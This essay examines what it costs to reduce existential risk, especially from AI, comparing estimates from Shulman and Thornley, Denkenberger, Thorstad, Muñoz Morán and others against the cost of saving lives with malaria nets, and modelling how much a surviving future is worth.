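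The weak point is the estimated cut in risk. On the cautious inputs, the package would cost more than it was worth to Americans alive today if it cut the risk by less than about 0.08 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley defend their figure by imagining a huge number of worlds that match the available evidence about ours, and claiming that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them. This restates the estimate without giving much reason to believe it. The case for the pandemic measures is stronger. Covid-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, so cutting the yearly chance of another such pandemic from 1% to 0.8% would be worth $32 billion a year, more than these measures cost. That argument doesn't apply to the AI work, which accounts for at most $10 billion of the package. More than 90% of the itemised cost is for biosecurity, so a good benefit-cost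 ratio for the whole package is little evidence that the AI work is worth funding.

Counting only present people also changes which precautions look best. Ord puts the chance of a full-scale nuclear war this century at 5%, but the chance that nuclear war destroys humanity's long-term potential at only 0.1%. Preventing nuclear war is therefore much more valuable for saving living people than for protecting the distant future. Refuges in which a small group could survive and rebuild are much more valuable for the distant future, since almost everyone alive would still die. Shulman and Thornley would fund refuges according to what citizens are willing to pay out of concern for future generations. At $5 a year per American, that would be $1.65 billion a year.

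They argue that a government following this test would achieve most of the reduction in existential risk that a government devoted to the far future would, because further spending has steeply diminishing returns. Suppose there is a 10% chance this decade that an engineered pathogen starts to spread and, if it does, a 10% chance that it causes an existential catastrophe. The risk of catastrophe is then 1%. Safer laboratories might halve the first chance, and early detection might halve the second. Either measure alone would remove half a percentage point of risk, but adding the other would remove only another quarter of a point.

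### Lower forecasts of risk

Ord's estimates are high compared with those of many forecasters. In 2022 more than 200 people, including subject experts and superforecasters (people with strong records of accurate prediction), took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Its headline forecasts put the risk of extinction at 0.3% by 2050 and 1% by 2100. A later analysis applied Shulman and Thornley's method to these forecasts, with a VSL of $7 million and a 3% discount rate, to find what a 1% proportional cut in each risk would be worth to the US government:

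| Risk | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any catastrophe killing over 10% of humanity | $16.5 billion | $44.2 billion | $24.9 billion |
| AI catastrophe of that size | $0.2 billion | $8.4 billion | $5.9 billion |
| Extinction from any cause | $1.9 billion | $34.5 billion | $27.5 billion |
| Extinction from AI | $0.02 billion | $3.4 billion | $10.5 billion |

These values are large for such small changes in risk. A 1% proportional cut in a 0.3% risk lowers it by only 0.3 basis points. Some values decline from 2050 to 2100, even though the risk keeps growing, because discounting shrinks later benefits.

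The AI rows use the superforecasters' estimates, which put extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%. The domain experts estimated 3%, which would make the cut about eight times as valuable. All these forecasts were made before most of the recent progress in AI, so the figures for 2030 in particular are a poor guide to the risk now.

### Why a donor needs a stricter test

A VSL of $14.2 million is about 2,800 times the $5,000 it costs to save a life with malaria nets. The VSL is higher because it reflects what people in a rich country will pay from their own incomes to protect themselves. A government acting for those people has reason to use it, but a donor who cares equally about people everywhere can save far more lives elsewhere for the same money.

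The donor counts more of the benefit than the government does, since extinction would also kill the 96% of people who are not American. But to match nets, a project would still need benefits nearly 120 times its costs by the government's test ($470 billion against $4 billion per basis point). Shulman and Thornley's package falls short. Cutting the risk of a catastrophe that kills 5 billion people by 0.1 percentage points would save 5 million lives worldwide in expectation, at $80,000 each. With their preferred 0.5-point cut, the cost per life is $16,000, still about three times that of nets. The best measures in the package could do much better than its average, but the calculation doesn't identify them.

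An earlier estimate, Gregory Lewis's *The Person-Affecting Value of Existential Risk Reduction* (2018), supports the same conclusion. Lewis counted only the 7.6 billion people then alive, who had an average of 32.5 years left to live. In an extinction, they would lose 247 billion years of life. He assumed a 1% extinction risk over the century and used Millett and Snyder-Beattie's proxy for the cost of risk reduction. His average result was $9,200 per year of life saved, which is cheap by the standards of government safety policy but about 110 times what nets cost per healthy year ($83).

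### Whether future people have to count

Some advocates of work on existential risk say that there is no need to mention future generations, because a good chance of everyone dying soon is reason enough to act. A contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum tested this by comparing costs per present life saved, and concluded that ranking existential risk clearly above other causes may require caring about future people:

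| Type of work | Cost per present life saved, or equivalent |
|---|---|
| AI risk | $375 |
| Farm animal welfare | $450 |
| Biological risk | $1,000 |
| Nuclear war | $1,250 |
| Global health | $4,500 |

The contributor treated these figures as roughly equal, since any of them could be wrong by a factor of 10 or 100. The AI figure assumes that $3 billion would reduce the risk from 10% to 9.9%. The animal figure depends heavily on how much a chicken's suffering matters compared with a human's.

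The figures for biological risk and nuclear war favor risk reduction more than they appear to. Millett and Snyder-Beattie's $250 billion gives a cost of about $104,000 per life for biological risk, which the contributor lowered about a hundredfold because they considered the original conservative. The nuclear estimate was meant to assume that risk is equally hard to reduce, but it used $25 billion. Using $250 billion would give $12,500 per life, which is less cost-effective than global health.

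The main reply strengthened the case for caution, because these figures are mostly averages and a donor pays for the next project. One commenter thought the first $1 billion spent on existential risk was probably very cost-effective, but expected tens of billions more to be spent over the coming decades, with returns perhaps 10 to 100 times lower. Nobody has measured what it costs to lower the risk by one percentage point, but it might cost $10 billion today, which would save lives about 20 times as cheaply as GiveWell's top charities. The next percentage point might cost $100 billion or more, which would remove most of that advantage.

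Another commenter pointed out that the people alive today will age and die over the century, so a catastrophe in 2090 would take few years of life from them. Multiplying a century's risk by 8 billion lives therefore overstates what they stand to lose. Biosecurity also prevents ordinary epidemics and smaller pandemics, which raises its value to people alive today.

The commenter who raised diminishing returns still thought that reducing existential risk could compete for first place even if only present lives count. But he thought a donor would probably have to value future generations at least 10 to 100 times as much as the present one to rank it clearly first.

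## How much does it cost to reduce existential risk from AI?

A donor who has decided how much to pay for a basis point of risk reduction still needs to know what one costs through AI safety work. No trial can measure this, so analysts estimate the reduction in risk in three main ways. In a top-down estimate, they start with the total risk from AI, assume that safety work can remove some share of it, and divide that reduction by the cost of the work. In an elicited estimate, they ask experts how much a given sum would achieve. In a bottom-up estimate, they count what a project produces, such as trained researchers or new laws, and then work out how much each of these reduces the risk. Many published estimates combine the three.

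### A share of the whole risk

NunoSempere's benchmark for technical safety research is a top-down estimate. He guesses that the AI safety community has so far reduced existential risk by between 0.01 and 2 percentage points. He puts the community at 300 to 10,000 people, who cost $70,000 to $150,000 a year each and have worked for an average of 3 to 7 years. For example, 2,000 people working for five years at $100,000 a year would cost $1 billion. If they had reduced existential risk by one percentage point, each basis point would have cost $10 million. His full range is $1.8 million to $1.25 billion per basis point.

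His guess about the risk reduction spans a factor of 200 and is based only on his judgement that the reduction is not completely insignificant but definitely below 5%. SoGive, which commissioned the work, suspected that the reduction could be higher. He still prefers to start by estimating the whole community's effect, because the chance that one researcher averts a catastrophe is too small to have intuitions about.

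To get from this average to the effect of the next dollar, most top-down models assume logarithmic returns, which means that each doubling of the total work removes the same amount of risk. The next dollar then does less good in proportion to the total already spent:

**cut in risk per dollar = risk × share removed by a doubling ÷ (0.69 × total spending)**

The 0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2. Suppose the risk is 10%, the field will spend $3 billion in total, and doubling that spending would remove 3% of the risk, or 30 basis points. The extra $3 billion would reduce risk at an average cost of $100 million per basis point, but the first dollars of it would do so at $69 million per basis point. If the field were going to spend $30 billion instead, the cost for the first extra dollars would be $690 million per basis point.

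### AI safety compared with resilient foods

*Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes* (Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues, 2022) used this method to compare two ways of protecting the long-term future: research on resilient foods and research on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every human task at least as well as people. Resilient foods, such as mushrooms or protein from bacteria that feed on natural gas, need little or no sunlight, so they could keep people alive if smoke from a nuclear war blocked the sun for years.

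Their inputs for AGI safety, adapted from earlier work at Oxford, were:

| Input | Mean | 5th to 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Total existential risk over 100 years | 16% | 2.3% to 38% |
| Share of that risk due to AGI | 26% | 6.4% to 58% |
| Risk from AGI, estimated directly | 8% | 0.8% to 20% |
| Safety researchers by the time AGI is dangerous | 500 | 90 to 1,000 |
| Share of bad outcomes averted by doubling the work | 3% | 0.1% to 10% |
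| Researchers eventually gained by adding one now | 2.3 | 0.75 to 5 |
| Cost of a research career | $6 million | $3 million to $10 million |

Multiplying the first two rows gives a risk from AGI of about 4%. Denkenberger and colleagues gave that method two-thirds of the weight and the direct estimate of 8% one-third, for a risk of about 5.4%. Doubling the number of researchers from 500 would remove 3% of this risk, or 16 basis points. Because returns are logarithmic, the first extra researcher reduces risk 1.4 times as much as the average extra researcher, and also brings the equivalent of 2.3 researchers into the field. With these mean values, a career costing $6 million cuts risk by about 0.11 basis points, or $56 million per basis point.

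The simulation gives a range of about $10 million to $5 billion. The $56 million figure excludes the additional recruits' pay, an omission the paper describes as generous to AGI safety. Including it would raise the cost to about $130 million.

For resilient foods, the paper relied partly on a survey sent to 32 researchers who study global catastrophes, eight of whom replied. On average, they estimated that a full-scale nuclear war would destroy 42% of humanity's long-term potential, and that spending roughly $100 million on resilient foods would avert 30% of that loss. Anders Sandberg, one of the paper's four authors, separately gave mean estimates of 7% and 20%.

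With a 0.6% yearly chance of war and preparations that stay useful for 20 years, the survey answers imply that the programme would save about 1.5% of humanity's potential. At the paper's mean cost of $80 million, that is roughly $500,000 per basis point. The results favoured resilient foods in every comparison:

| Money for resilient foods | Advantage over AGI safety (survey) | Confidence | Advantage (Sandberg) | Confidence |
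|---|---|---|---|---|
| The next dollar | 400 times | 98% | 100 times | 99% |
| Average of the first $100 million | 20 times | 92% | 10 times | 97% |
| The 100 millionth dollar | 6 times | 84% | 4 times | 93% |

Most of the advantage in the top row comes from how little had been spent on resilient foods. The paper puts that spending at under $1 million, while it evaluates AGI safety after $3 billion of spending, the cost of 500 careers. If doubling spending did the same amount of good in both fields, logarithmic returns alone would make the next dollar 3,000 times as effective in resilient foods. Logarithmic returns are a convenient assumption, and nobody has tested whether they hold across this range of spending.

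The survey is also weak evidence. Four of the eight respondents had ties to the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), the group that promotes resilient foods, and two co-wrote the paper. The questions presupposed that the work would help. The paper acknowledges these biases and warns that the percentages cover only the uncertainty within the model.

A companion paper, *Long Term Cost-Effectiveness of Interventions for Loss of Electricity/Industry*, made the same comparison for disasters that shut down industry. It reported only 50% to 88% confidence that spending about $40 million on preparation would be more cost-effective than AGI safety. Denkenberger and colleagues concluded that AGI safety was the more important problem and deserved more money in total. A neglected field can be the best place for the next dollar even if it needs much less money overall.

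These results are based on a much smaller field than today's. The 2022 paper put spending on AGI safety at about $10 million a year. The figures in the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a mid-2026 list of funders, add up to roughly $550 million for 2025 and $1.8 billion expected for 2026, with some double counting. A lifetime total of $3 billion now looks far too low. If the total reaches $30 billion and the other inputs stay the same, the cost rises from $56 million to $560 million per basis point. Assuming a risk from AI well above 5.4% would lower the cost, which is inversely proportional to the risk.

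### Microdooms

Single careers and small grants change the risk by much less than a basis point, so *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety* uses a smaller unit. A microdoom is a one-in-a-million chance of existential catastrophe, and 100 microdooms make a basis point. Averting one saves 8,000 present lives in expectation, which would cost $40 million through malaria nets. The post offers three simple models of a career in AI safety, all of which assume that the risk from AI is above 20%:

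| Model | Main assumptions | Microdooms averted per career |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic returns | 100,000 people would cut risk by 20 percentage points | 49 |
| Unequal talent | The 350 people now in the field cut risk by 10 points, and a tenth of them do 90% of the good | 31 for the median person, 286 on average |
| Straight line | Growing from 350 people to 10,000 would cut risk by 10 points | 10 |

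If a career costs $6 million, averting 49 microdooms per career costs about $12 million per basis point, and averting 10 costs $60 million per basis point. The average of 286 microdooms is 10 percentage points divided by 350 existing staff, so it is a poor guide to what a newcomer would add.

The logarithmic model is very sensitive to the size of the field. It gives 49 microdooms when 350 people work on AI safety and only 5 when 3,500 do. It also implies that the first 350 people achieve about half of the risk reduction that 100,000 could achieve and, implausibly, that the second person to join the field cut the risk by 1.2 percentage points.

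The post concludes that another professional averts at least one microdoom, but only because each model assumes that the field can cut risk by 10 or 20 percentage points. One commenter objected that some research would have happened later anyway and that most of it has little lasting influence. Another noted that a microdoom refers to risk over all time. Two people who agree on how far a project lowers the risk this decade can still disagree a hundredfold about how many microdooms it averts, if one expects the dangerous period to last a hundred times as long.

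More recent estimates are lower. *What is the expected value of working on AI safety?*, from 2026, allows for the chance that someone else would have filled the job. It values an early-career researcher's work at a few million dollars a year in equivalent donations to GiveWell's charities, using inputs its author considers very conservative. At $3 million a year, this is equivalent to saving 600 lives a year. Counting only people alive today, that is 0.075 microdooms a year, or 3 over a 40-year career.

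*Introducing Impact List* (July 2026) presents a website that ranks 73 wealthy philanthropists by the estimated good their donations do. For work on catastrophes, the site estimates the cost of changing an event's probability by one in a million. The default for AI safety has been about $1.2 million, or $120 million per basis point. Language models produce most of the site's estimates by combining existing research, much of it from the effective altruism movement. The figure therefore partly summarizes older guesses, so its closeness to some of them adds little support. The site also doesn't separate average from marginal effects.

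### Counting years of research

In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that does research and trains researchers, commissioned a set of bottom-up models to help it choose between training programmes. They count quality-adjusted research years. One such year is a year's work by a research scientist of average ability in machine learning, at peak productivity, on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness (making AI systems resist inputs designed to fool them). Work by a student, or on a less relevant topic, counts for less. A programme's benefit is the expected number of research years with it, minus the number without it:

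| Programme | Cost | Research years gained | Research years per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas Fellowship, for young students | $9 million | 43 | 4.7 |
| University student group | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
| Prize for detecting hidden flaws in models | $65,000 | 26 | 390 |
| Workshop at NeurIPS, a large AI conference | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
| Social event at NeurIPS | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |

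The ranking depends heavily on when the research happens. In the models, research loses 20% of its value with each year of delay, on the argument that early researchers shape a young field. At that rate, one year of research today is worth six years of research done eight years from now. If safety research instead becomes 20% more valuable each year, as AI systems come to resemble the dangerous ones, one year today is worth only 0.23 years of research done eight years from now, which favours students over professionals.

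Many of the other inputs are guesses. *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* describes most of its assumptions as "imputed second-hand following a short moment of thought", with later adjustments.

The Center's models deliberately stop at research years, since going further would mean assuming how research affects the final outcome. A comparison with malaria nets requires such an assumption. If a 30-year career averts 10 microdooms, the lowest figure in the microdoom post, each research year averts a third of a microdoom. The social event's 150 research years would then cut existential risk by half a basis point, saving the lives of 400,000 people alive today for $5,200, or just over a cent each.

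That result is not credible. One evening event probably doesn't cause 150 years of good research, and the years it does cause may be worth much less than the average. Each step in a bottom-up estimate can look reasonable on its own, but errors in the same direction multiply. The model is more useful for investigating why a $9 million fellowship scores so much lower than a student group, because the doubtful estimate of how much research reduces risk affects both programmes.

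Measuring progress in research years also leaves out lobbying and government work. A bottom-up model of a policy campaign would multiply the increase in a law's chance of passing by the amount the law would reduce the risk. In a hypothetical example, if a $2 million campaign raised the chance by one percentage point and the law would cut risk by 50 basis points, the campaign would reduce expected risk by half a basis point, at a cost of $4 million per basis point. Researchers could study votes and speeches to estimate the change in the law's chance of passing, but the law's effect on risk is as uncertain as any top-down guess.

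Some of the earlier steps could be tested. NunoSempere suggests comparing people who narrowly got into a fellowship with people who narrowly missed out, to see whether the fellowship changed their careers. He recommends estimating intermediate results like this, but says only "maybe" to estimating risk reduction directly.

### When safety work backfires

Safety work can also raise the risk it is meant to lower, a possibility that all the estimates so far leave out. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) warns that naive attempts to advance safety may do this. A technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better product, which can bring in money for building stronger models. A badly designed law could move development to less careful companies or countries, or turn politicians against better laws later.

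Warnings about AI can also attract people who want to build it. NunoSempere observes that the rationality community, where much early concern about AI risk arose, was involved in founding DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. He isn't sure that the AI safety community has done more good than harm, but his benchmark counts only the benefits. A speaker quoted in *Expected ethical value of a career in AI safety* mentions, without endorsing it, a similar view that drawing attention to the danger sped up AI progress.

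Suppose a project lowers the risk by an amount r if it goes well and raises it by the same amount if it backfires, which happens with probability q. Its expected effect is

**(1 − q) × r − q × r = (1 − 2q) × r**

A project that would cost $100 million per basis point if it were certain to help then has these expected costs:

| Chance of backfire (q) | Share of the benefit left (1 − 2q) | Cost per basis point |
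|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | $100 million |
| 0.1 | 80% | $125 million |
| 0.25 | 50% | $200 million |
| 0.4 | 20% | $500 million |
| 0.45 | 10% | $1 billion |
| 0.5 | 0% | No expected benefit at any price |

Even at q = 0.45, the project stays under the $4 billion ceiling set by malaria nets, but many other risk projects would now be more cost-effective. Small changes in q also matter more as it approaches 0.5. Raising q from 0.1 to 0.15 removes an eighth of the remaining benefit, while raising it from 0.4 to 0.45 removes half. Few people could say with confidence whether 0.4 or 0.45 better describes an AI policy campaign.

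The harm may be larger or smaller than the benefit. If a failure would do twice as much damage as a success would do good, the project has no expected benefit once q reaches one third. If the damage would be only half as large as the good, a project with q = 0.4 keeps 40% of its benefit, compared with 20% when the two are equal.

Denkenberger and colleagues left net harm out of their comparison because it seemed possible for both causes and they saw no obvious reason why it would affect one more than the other. But net harm cancels out only if it is equally likely for both. If its probability, q, were 0.1 for resilient foods and 0.4 for AI safety, the advantage of resilient foods would grow fourfold. They deduct up to a few per cent from the value of resilient foods in case a backup food supply makes governments less afraid of nuclear war, but make no similar deduction for AI safety.

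Donors can reduce the risk of backfiring by choosing projects with fewer ways to do harm. NunoSempere gives the example of interpretability, the study of what happens inside an AI model. He also suggests that drawing more attention to AI may do little further damage now that everyone knows about it, so the risk of backfiring may be lower now than past cases imply.

### Whether funders use these estimates

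Funders use some numbers but publish very few. Michaël Trazzi asked in *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?* (2025) whether anyone had published estimates of, for example, how much giving $10 million to a particular group would reduce extinction risk. Michael Dickens answered that there was no AI safety equivalent of GiveWell. He said rough estimates were possible, but readers would disagree about the inputs, and changing the inputs would radically change the results. He still thought people should make more of these estimates.

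A staff member at Longview Philanthropy replied that the organization does use cost-effectiveness estimates when it advises donors who give more than $100,000 a year to AI safety. Longview says its recommendations include quantitative predictions of a grant's key outcomes. These predictions can usually be checked later, which makes them more like estimates of research years than estimates of basis points of existential risk reduction.

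Giving What We Can, which advises donors, examined one of Longview's funds in its *Evaluation report* (Townsend, 2023). The reviewers found that Longview considers what would happen without the grant, how the project is supposed to work, its possible downsides, and expert opinion. They judged the grants plausibly very cost-effective but found no clear reason to prefer either Longview's fund or the Long-Term Future Fund over the other. They reported that experts often disagree about whether a grant is positive or negative. Giving What We Can had helped set up the Longview fund and could see only some of the private material.

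The Long-Term Future Fund has used a simpler score. Its managers rated each application from −5 to +5, and the fund approved those whose average passed a threshold, which was 2.9 at one point. Managers could use negative ratings for harmful projects, but a rating of 3 doesn't correspond to any particular reduction in risk.

Claire Zabel, who worked at GiveWell and later on AI safety at Open Philanthropy, gave Trazzi several reasons for the lack of published estimates. AI changes so quickly that an estimate soon goes out of date. A research method can fall out of fashion within a few years, and an election can greatly reduce the value of a group that works with one party. There are also fewer small and medium-sized donors who would act on the results. Austin Chen of Manifund, a platform for funding projects, added that large funders gain little from publishing and that critics in a small field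 have to work alongside the people they criticise.

Outsiders have tried to fill the gap. *‘GiveWell for AI Safety’* describes a May 2025 attempt to evaluate further donations to AI safety non-profits, which its author spent about 20 hours thinking about. Chen reported in April 2026 that he and a colleague had published a cost-effectiveness analysis of YouTube channels about AI safety, and that Manifund was not preparing any others.

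## How much is the future worth if extinction is avoided?

The ceiling of $4 billion per basis point is based only on people alive today. A donor who also counts future generations needs to know how much more human life would follow if humanity survived this century. That depends mostly on how high extinction risk will be in later centuries.

### The same risk in every century

Toby Ord's simplest model has two inputs. Each century that humanity survives has the same value, v, and each century carries the same risk of extinction, r. Humanity survives one century with probability 1 − r, two with probability (1 − r)², and so on. The expected value of the future is therefore

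**v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r**

At Ord's estimate of a one-in-six risk, the future is worth five centuries.

Suppose a project cuts this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, and leaves later risks unchanged. The chance of surviving this century rises by f × r. Surviving it brings v for this century and v(1 − r)/r for all the later ones, which add up to v/r. The project is worth

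**f × r × v/r = f·v**

Halving this century's risk adds half a century's value, whether the risk was 20% or 0.02%. A larger risk means the project can remove more, but it also shortens the expected future that the project protects, and the two effects cancel out. Removing all of this century's risk would add only one century's value.

A basis point is an absolute cut, so its value is 0.0001 × v/r, which does depend on the risk:

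| Risk in every century | Expected future, in centuries | Value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth | Value of cutting it by one basis point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 6 | 5 | 0.1 centuries | 0.0006 centuries |
| 1% | 99 | 0.1 centuries | 0.01 centuries |
| 0.1% | 999 | 0.1 centuries | 0.1 centuries |

In *High risk, low reward* (2023), the philosopher David Thorstad concludes from this model that each basis point of risk reduction is worth less if existential risk stays high forever. This is awkward for people who think the risk is high, because they usually treat that as a reason to spend more on reducing it.

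If the population stays at 8 billion, each century contains 800 billion years of life. At a constant extinction risk of one in six per century, humanity's expected future is six centuries, so reducing the risk by one basis point (0.01 percentage points) saves an expected 480 million years of life. Buying as many healthy years through malaria nets, at $83 each, would cost about $40 billion. In this case, counting future people raises the ceiling tenfold, which is far from astronomical.

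Making a cut in extinction risk permanent helps less than one might expect. Thorstad shows that a project that lowers the risk by a fraction f in every century adds f/(1 − f) × v/r, where v is the value of a century and r is the risk per century before the cut. If r is 20%, a permanent cut of one-tenth adds five-ninths of a century's value, and a cut of nine-tenths adds the value of 45 centuries.

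### The time of perils

The result changes if the present danger is temporary. Suppose the risk is one in six this century and 0.01% in every later one. If humanity survives this century, it can expect to last about 10,000 centuries. Cutting this century's risk by one basis point is then worth 0.0001 × 10,000, or one century, which is about 1,700 times its value under constant risk. Buying the same benefit at the price of nets would cost $66 trillion.

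This is the time of perils hypothesis in its most favourable form. If the dangerous period lasts longer, humanity has to survive the rest of it as well, so each extra century at one in six removes about a sixth of the benefit. Applying Thorstad's formula to a one-basis-point cut this century gives these values, in centuries:

| Dangerous centuries, including this one | Later risk of 1% | Later risk of 0.1% | Later risk of 0.01% |
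|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.008 | 0.08 | 0.83 |
| 5 | 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.48 |
| 10 | 0.002 | 0.02 | 0.19 |
| 20 | 0.0009 | 0.004 | 0.03 |
| 50 | 0.0006 | 0.0006 | 0.0007 |

The future has a very high expected value only if the dangerous period is short and the risk afterwards is very low. Thorstad compares two people who each face a 20% daily chance of death. One faces it for a weekend and should do almost anything to survive. The other faces it for a year, will almost certainly die, and would do better to enjoy the time left.

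Thorstad examines three reasons for expecting the risk to fall so far and finds none convincing. The first, which Ord takes from the astronomer Carl Sagan, is that humanity will become wise enough to handle its technology. Thorstad considers whether a world government could bring this about, since it would care about everyone's survival. But some countries already contain more than 5% of humanity, so a world government would protect at most 20 times as many people as their governments do now, while the risk would have to fall by a factor of about 1,700, from one in six to 0.01%.

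The second reason is economic. In a model by Leopold Aschenbrenner, as people grow richer, they gain less from further consumption and have more to lose, so they spend more on safety until the risk falls towards zero. Thorstad objects that the model treats consumption as the source of danger, whereas most of the risk that worries people comes from new technology. The model also assumes that societies spend the best possible amount on safety, which they have not done so far.

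The third is that settlements on other planets would survive a disaster on Earth. They would protect against asteroids and supervolcanoes, but Ord estimates the total existential risk from natural causes at only 1 in 10,000 this century. A hostile artificial intelligence or an engineered pathogen could probably reach Mars too.

Thorstad sets aside a fourth argument, that advanced AI might end the dangerous period by helping some authority control every other risk. This is a serious omission, because AI is the largest single risk in Ord's estimates and the development most likely to change the other risks quickly.

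### Growth and the length of a cut

Ord's model assumes that the value of each century is fixed and that a project affects only one century. *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, Arvo Muñoz Morán's 2023 report for Rethink Priorities, relaxes both assumptions. Its model works in years, and each year can have its own risk and value. A project cuts the risk by a fraction f for a chosen number of years, which Muñoz Morán calls its persistence. The project's value is the expected value of the future with it, minus the expected value without it.

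In one worked example, extinction risk is 0.2229% a year for a century, which adds up to 20%, and 0.01% a year after that. The world ends after 10,000 years at the latest. Under these assumptions, the future is worth 5,116.5 years like the present one. A project that halves the risk for five years raises this to 5,145.2, a gain of 28.6 years. It removes about 56 basis points of risk in total, so each basis point is worth roughly half a year.

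Muñoz Morán then tries a much smaller project and several paths for the value of the future. With linear growth, the second century is twice as valuable as the first and the third is three times as valuable. With quadratic growth they are 4 and 9 times as valuable, and with cubic growth 8 and 27 times. Logistic growth is explosive at first and then levels off. The table shows what it is worth to cut the risk by 0.01% of its own level for five years, measured in years of today's world:

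| Path of value | Constant risk | Time of perils | Two dangerous periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| No growth | 0.0005 | 0.009 | 0.007 |
| Linear | 0.003 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Quadratic | 0.025 | 182 | 147 |
| Cubic | 0.3 | 54,600 | 44,100 |
| Logistic | 180 | 8,620 | 6,990 |

At a risk of 0.22% a year, five years of this proportional cut removes only about a hundredth of a basis point.

Growth adds the most value when humanity is likely to survive for a long time. In a time of perils, where risk is high now but falls later, replacing no growth with cubic growth multiplies the project's value about 6 million times. Under constant risk, the same change multiplies it fewer than 700 times, because humanity probably dies out before the most valuable centuries. Logistic growth adds much more value under constant risk because it comes early. Adding a second dangerous period to the time of perils lowers the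 project's value by only 18% or 19%, so the project keeps most of its value even if risk rises again for a while.

Thorstad finds the same interaction. With quadratic growth, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 4.5 centuries if risk is a constant 20%, and about 50,000 centuries if it is a constant 0.2%. He doubts that cubic growth is realistic, since it would require people to settle space in every direction at once for many centuries.

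The persistence of a cut in risk has a smaller effect. In a time of perils without growth, a cut that lasts 50 years is ten times as valuable as one that lasts 5, but extending it from 50 years to 500 only slightly more than doubles its value, since most of the extra years fall after the danger has passed. Muñoz Morán suspects that few cuts last more than 50 years, because laws and technologies change and somebody else might have taken the same precaution a few years later. Even if the cut lasts no more than 50 years, the value of the project ranges from one ten-thousandth of a year to about 550,000 years. Rethink Priorities' *Causes and uncertainty*, which introduces the series that includes Muñoz Morán's report, concludes that the value is astronomical only under a select few assumptions.

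### Estimates of a vast future

The best-known case for putting the far future first starts from the number of people it could hold. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill (2021), in *The case for strong longtermism*, use scenarios from Toby Newberry:

| Scenario | Duration in centuries | Lives per century | Future lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth only | 10^4 | 10^10 | 10^14 |
| Earth, with conscious digital minds | 10^4 | 10^14 | 10^18 |
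| Solar System | 10^8 | 10^19 | 10^27 |
| Milky Way | 10^11 | 10^25 | 10^36 |
| Milky Way, with digital minds | 10^11 | 10^34 | 10^45 |

The average depends mostly on the largest scenario that a person takes at all seriously. A 0.01% credence in the fourth row adds 10^32 expected lives, which makes the first row's contribution negligible. Greaves and MacAskill think any reasonable estimate is at least 10^24. They repeat their calculations with 10^18 and 10^14 to avoid relying on tiny credences in speculative scenarios. The 10^14 estimate excludes digital minds and life beyond Earth.

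They then compare the lives that $100 would save in expectation with the 0.025 lives it would save through malaria nets, at $4,000 each:

| Use of $100 | 10^24 future lives | 10^18 | 10^14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Preventing pandemics | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| AI safety and policy | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |

On the most cautious estimate of the future, only the AI work beats bed nets. The estimate for AI work assumes that the chance of an AI catastrophe this century is 0.1% and that $1 billion would avert 1% of that risk. That would reduce the risk by a tenth of a basis point, at $10 billion per basis point. Counting only present lives, the cost is $12,500 per life saved, more than for nets. With 10^14 future lives, it falls to $1. Greaves and MacAskill admit that they have no hard evidence for the effect of the spending.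 They consider their inputs conservative, and many estimates of the cost of AI safety work are indeed far below $10 billion per basis point.

Their cautious estimate of the future still assumes that any time of perils will soon end, because humanity can expect to last 10,000 centuries only if its extinction risk averages about 0.01% per century. If the risk stayed at one in six per century, surviving this century would bring only six more centuries and 60 billion lives. The AI work would then save 0.06 lives per $100, still more than twice as many as bed nets, but the pandemic work would save only about 0.00001.

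### Thorstad's three corrections

*Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad 2023) argues that calculations like these leave out factors that would shrink the result by several orders of magnitude.

One mistake is to confuse cumulative risk, the chance of extinction at any time over a long span, with the risk in a single period. The philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined 10^16 future lives on Earth over a billion years, and calculated that cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth 100 million lives. But for humanity to have even a one-in-100-million chance of lasting that long, the risk in each century would have to be below about two in a million, roughly 100,000 times lower than Ord's estimate for this century. People alive today cannot keep the risk that low for their distant descendants. The objection is much weaker if the risk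 will fall by itself after this century, because a cut made now would then reduce cumulative risk by almost as much.

Another mistake is to ignore background risk. A project that prevents an engineered pandemic does little for the far future if AI or nuclear war then destroys humanity anyway. Thorstad reworks Millett and Snyder-Beattie's estimates for biosecurity, in which $250 billion lowers biological risk by 1% of its starting level. He first adds a total risk of 20% per century from all causes, and then lets the spending affect only this century:

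| Starting biological risk | Original cost per life-year | With background risk | With background risk and a one-century effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% per century | $0.125 | $50 | $250 |
| 0.014% per century | $18 | $7,100 | $35,000 |

Nets cost about $83 per healthy year, so the spending goes from far more cost-effective than nets to less cost-effective. The first correction alone raises the cost 400-fold. Both rows still rely on the $250 billion placeholder.

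Thorstad's third complaint is that Greaves and MacAskill estimate future population from how many people a region could support, whereas demographers estimate it from how many children people will have. Women now have about 2.3 children each on average, down from more than five in 1965, and the average is well below two in many countries. Thorstad cites a projection by Mike Geruso and Dean Spears in which it settles at 1.66. The population then peaks and shrinks, and only 20 to 30 billion more people are ever born, even if no catastrophe occurs. On that projection, reducing extinction risk by one basis point would save 2 to 3 million future lives on average, about three times the 800,000 present lives it would save. Raising the birth rate might then add more future people than preventing extinction would. However, the projection assumes that current behaviour continues for many centuries,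 and it leaves out digital minds, which Thorstad accepts could multiply much faster than people.

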